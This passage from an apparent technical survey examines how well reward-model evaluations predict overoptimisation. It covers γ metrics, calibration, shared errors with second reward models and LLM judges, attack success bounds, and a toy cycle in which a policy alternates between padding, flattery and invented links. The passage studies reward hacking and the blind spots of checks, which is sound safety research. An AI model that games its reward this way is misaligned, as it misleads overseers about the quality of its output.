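Some of the weakness comes from the test sets. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 ways of building one, using 14 public reward models and a set of 500 mathematics problems. They first measured how badly each reward model could be overoptimised. A policy wrote 1,024 solutions per problem, the reward model selected the best of n for increasing n, and the researchers fitted one curve to the reward model's score and another to true quality. Their measure is

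$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^{k}|f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^{k}f(x)\,dx}$$

where f is the curve for true quality, g is the curve for the reward model, x is the square root of the KL distance, and k is the end of the measured range. If the area between the curves is 4 and the area under f is 10, γ is 0.4. A perfect reward model would have a γ of zero. Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scored solutions per reward model, so a short test that predicts it would be valuable.

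The table gives r², the share of the variation in γ that a test score accounts for. True quality here means the correctness of the final answer. The two figures are for policies built on Mistral and Llama 3.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | r² |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from an early GPT-4 | 0.03, 0.01 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from an early GPT-4 | 0.18, 0.12 |
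| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82, 0.60 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three restyled versions of one GPT-4o solution | 0.21, 0.07 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.92, 0.74 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.94, 0.84 |

RewardBench builds its mathematics pairs as in the first row, so its score there provides almost no information about γ. Human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could rank many of these pairs correctly by length alone. The reference pairs in adversarial preference optimization have a similar weakness.

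The high values come from only 14 reward models on one kind of task. Choosing the best of 1,024 solutions also moves the policy by only 5.9 nats, far less than a long PPO run. Kim and colleagues warn against building a test around γ alone. One design had an r² of nearly 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO results, where another design exceeded 0.83.

How well accuracy predicts the outcome also depends on the quality of the responses in the test. For PPO, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was most predictive when the preferred responses came from the top of the gold ranking and the rejected ones from the middle. For best-of-n sampling, it was most predictive when the test paired middling responses with poor ones. The PPO result fits the concern of Wolf and colleagues about errors among the highest-scoring responses, since a strongly optimised policy writes mostly those.

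The most important choice in retraining is whether the response pairs come from the current policy. Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on the same prompts but varied the share of prompts whose pairs the policy itself generated. As that share rose from none to all, accuracy on the policy's own responses rose from 58.7% to 66.0%, while accuracy on a public dataset's responses fell from 76.2% to 63.0%. Reward models that did well only on the public responses worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking.

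A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set can fall even as retraining makes it more accurate on the current policy's outputs. Using a fresh test set each round avoids this problem, but the pairs can then become easier or harder between rounds, as may have happened in the prover-verifier game. Developers can separate changes in the reward model from changes in the pairs' difficulty by testing the old and new reward models on the same fresh pairs.

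All these correlations compare separately trained reward models. None of the groups followed one reward model through several rounds of retraining. Retraining removes the errors that the last policy exploited and leaves others in place, so accuracy may well predict exploitability less reliably across rounds than across separately trained models.

### Calibration

Calibration error reveals overconfidence, which matters if developers want to interpret the size of a score difference. But it poorly predicts the outcome of training. Its rank correlation with the ratio Wen and colleagues measured was only 0.17 for best-of-n sampling and 0.06 for PPO.

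A reward model can have zero calibration error and still be useless. If it gives every response the same score, it predicts a 50% chance that either response in a pair is preferred, which is correct on average when the test lists the two responses in random order. Calibration can also change without affecting which responses are selected. Doubling every score makes the predicted probabilities more extreme and may ruin the calibration, but best-of-n sampling would still select the same responses. A change in calibration from one round to the next may therefore reflect only a change in the scale of the scores.

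### Second reward models and model judges

A second reward model misses any error that it shares with the first. To see how much this can hide, write the two scores for a response as

$$r_1=q+c+e_1,\qquad r_2=q+c+e_2$$

where q is true quality, c is an error common to both reward models, and e₁ and e₂ are errors peculiar to each. The difference between the scores is e₁ − e₂, so the common error cancels. Suppose a policy learns to pad its answers. Quality stays the same, c rises by 2 points, and e₁ rises by half a point. The first reward model's score goes up by 2.5 points and the second's by 2. A developer watching for divergence would see half a point, although the entire 2.5-point increase is false. This is the weakness of the more general reward model that Meta used to check Llama 2.

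Reward models can share errors that come from their base model as well as from their labels. Malik and colleagues had their reward models score responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models tended to rank responses from their own base model, or from a closely related model, higher than other reward models did. The effect was small, but it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. A second reward model trained on labels from new annotators, but built on the same base model, could therefore share some of the first one's errors.

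Language-model judges have the same problem, and the tests of Adv-RM's attacks give some idea of its size. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked Llama-Nemotron, people counted 83% of the attacks as successes and Llama 405B only 24%. At least 59% of the attacks would then be responses that people rejected and Llama 405B did not, which is about seven in ten of those that people rejected. (The figure is approximate, because people judged 50 pairs and the models 128. Llama 405B also had to prefer the ordinary response in both orders of presentation, so some misses were inconsistent verdicts, not a preference for the attack.)

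Judges can also err in the other direction. Of the attacks on the Skywork reward model that replaced words with synonyms, DeepSeek-R1 counted 56% as successes, people 20%, and Llama 405B 2%. A trend measured with one judge could therefore reflect a change in the type of attack as much as a change in the reward model. Having people recheck a sample from every round would help, though they accept some exploits too.

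### Attack success rates

An attack success rate measures how easily one search finds overrated responses. It is the most direct of these measures, and a fall from nearly 100% to nearly zero shows that something changed. A rate of zero is harder to interpret, because a different search might still find overrated responses.

Suppose an attacker fails on all 128 prompts in a test, the number that Bukharin and colleagues used with their language-model judges. If the attack really works on a share p of such prompts, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)^128. Setting this to 5% gives

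$$p=1-0.05^{1/128}\approx 0.023$$

so the test is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. A rate of 1% would produce no successes in 28% of such tests. To bring the bound down to 0.01%, the attacker would have to fail on about 30,000 prompts.

Whether 1% matters depends on how many responses the policy writes. If 1% of its responses were exploits, a training run that draws 100,000 responses would include about 1,000 exploits, which training would then reinforce. If the reward model scored exploits 0.2 points too high and everything else were equal, the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty of 0.04 implies that their share would rise from 1% to 60%.

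The bound is looser if the judge misses some successes. If it catches 71 of every 83 successes that people would count, as DeepSeek-R1's rate on Llama-Nemotron suggests, a true rate of 2.7% would fit the same result. At Llama 405B's rate on those attacks, a true rate of about 8% would fit. Prompts from a single dataset are also not fully independent, and none of these bounds applies to other kinds of prompts.

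A larger uncertainty is that the bound applies to only one attack. In Bukharin and colleagues' simulation, replacing words with synonyms revealed no severe errors, but Adv-RM's attacker found them on every test prompt. Adv-RM's own stopping rule has the same limitation. Limiting the length of the search creates a similar uncertainty. The prover-verifier experiments stopped each attacker after 8,000 steps, so it is unclear whether a verifier that withstood the attack would have withstood a longer one.

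### Steps before quality falls, and the gap to a gold model

The number of training steps before quality declines is a practical measure because developers can use it to judge how long they can safely train. It depends on the optimiser as well as the reward model, so a lower learning rate or a stronger KL penalty postpones the decline even if the reward model stays the same.

So does a reward model whose scores vary less. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise any reward by a given amount, whether the reward model's or the true one, has a lower bound that grows as

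$$V^{-1/3}$$

where V is the average variance of the reward model's scores over the initial policy's responses to a prompt. If V falls to an eighth of its value, the bound doubles. The policy has less to gain from choosing one response over another, so it moves more slowly towards good responses and exploits alike.

Razin and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a public reward model as the gold reward model. They compressed the gold scores without changing any ranking, to produce a reward model with perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five ordinary reward models. Over the same number of passes through the data, the policy trained on the compressed scores gained much less true quality than policies trained on less accurate reward models. After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance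 and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, partly because of the compressed reward model, and they point out that the relationship differs between sets of reward models.

Retraining could make a reward model's scores vary less between responses, for example by training it to stop rewarding many features. The policy would then take more training steps to overoptimise, and developers might attribute the delay to the reward model having fewer errors. They can check this by plotting quality against KL distance as well as against steps. A policy whose outputs have narrowed can also make a reward model look robust, because the policy no longer produces the responses that would expose the reward model's errors, and its near-identical responses get near-identical scores.

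A comparison of two rounds that stops training early could also favour the less faithful reward model. In the first couple of passes through the data, some imperfect reward models raised true quality faster than the gold reward model did. With longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes declined.

The gap to a gold reward model captures systematic errors that accuracy misses, but it also depends on how far the policy has moved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted gold scores with the formula R(d) = d(a − b ln d), where d is the square root of the KL distance. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gold score at 100 nats is 46% below the straight line it would follow if b were zero. At 25 nats it is 32% below. If a developer trained to 100 nats in round 1 and 25 nats in round 2, this percentage shortfall would shrink by almost a third with no change in the reward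 model. Wolf and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing scores at equal KL distances, so the narrowing gap they found is real when measured against their gold reward model.

A result from a simulation with a single gold reward model might not hold with a different one. When Wen and colleagues used a gold reward model trained on unflipped labels, the gold score hardly dropped as optimisation increased. When they used one trained with 15% of the labels flipped, the gold score declined for nearly all the reward models being tested.

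### A toy case of recurring exploits

Even an accurate measurement can mislead if it covers only the latest exploit. For example, a reward model might overrate padding by 3 points, flattery by 2 and invented links by 1. It penalises an exploit when its newest training data contain examples, and stops when they don't. The policy always adopts whichever unpenalised exploit adds most to its score. The starting policy sometimes invents links, so the reward model in round 1 already penalises them.

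| Round | Exploit penalised | Exploits open | Exploit the policy adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented links | Padding, flattery | Padding |
| 2 | Padding | Flattery, invented links | Flattery |
| 3 | Flattery | Padding, invented links | Padding |
| 4 | Padding | Flattery, invented links | Flattery |

At the start of each new round, the developers score the previous policy's responses with the new reward model and find that the exploit no longer works. The new reward model also ranks the newest comparisons correctly, which the old one did not. Both checks therefore indicate success in every round, even though two exploits are open each time because closing one reopens another. Invented links remain an open exploit from round 2 onwards, but nobody notices because the policy can always get a higher reward another way.

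The gap between reward and quality would be 3 points in round 1, 2 in round 2, 3 in round 3 and 2 in round 4. Developers who stopped after two rounds would report that the gap had narrowed by a third. They would see the cycle if they ran all four rounds. A test that retries every exploit found so far would also reveal it, because padding works again in round 3.

If the developers instead kept all their comparisons, the reward model would penalise both links and padding in round 2, leaving flattery as the only exploit, and would penalise all three by round 3. The exploits recur entirely because of which data the developers chose to train on, and none of the round-by-round checks would have revealed this.

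Real reward models retain more of what they learned earlier. Wolf and colleagues saw gains even when they used only the newest comparisons, which makes a perfect cycle unlikely in their setting, but average scores can't rule out that a few exploits came back.

### Six checks

A stronger test of convergence would include a frozen control, retries of all old exploits, a new kind of attacker, and an independent judge that neither supplied the grader's labels nor learned from the same data. Optimisation pressure should be equal in each round, or the effect of weaker pressure will look like an improvement in the grader. The test should ideally run for more than four rounds, because slow changes, like the late drop in bias in *Alignment Tampering*, can take that long to appear.

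Kirchner and colleagues' prover-verifier experiments come closest to satisfying all six checks, partly because they use problems with known answers. No study in the table reports testing each new grader against the exploits from all earlier rounds. "Not reported" means the paper's main account of its results does not mention the check.

| Study | Frozen control | Old exploits retried | New kind of attacker | Independent judge | Equal pressure in each round | More than four rounds |
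|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touvron and colleagues, Llama 2 | Not reported | On the policy only | Not reported | People, final version only | No, PPO added late | Yes, five versions |
| Bai and colleagues, weekly updates | Partly, old data against mixed data | Not reported | Not reported | No, same pool of crowdworkers | Only in the data comparison | About five weekly updates |
| Cheng and colleagues, adversarial preference optimization | Partly, baseline also lacked GPT-4's answers | Not reported | Not reported | People, on 100 queries | Yes, best of four | No, three |
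| Bukharin and colleagues, Adv-RM | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Language models only | Yes, same attack set-up | No, stopped after two |
| Beigi and colleagues, retraining on the Hacker's responses | Yes | Partly, three known exploits measured in the policy | Not reported | Partly, length counted directly | One round only | No, one |
| Wolf and colleagues, simulated retraining | Yes, round 1 | Not reported | Not reported | No, gold reward model also labelled the data | Yes, 6,000 steps | No, four |
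| Kirchner and colleagues, prover-verifier game | Yes, round 0 verifier | Not reported | Partly, three attackers trained afresh | Yes, known answers | Yes, up to 8,000 steps | Yes, five |
| Hong and colleagues, *Cooper* | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Yes, known answers | Runs of equal length | Yes, updated every step |
| Shao and colleagues, *DeepSeekMath-V2* | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Experts, final model only | Not reported | Not reported |
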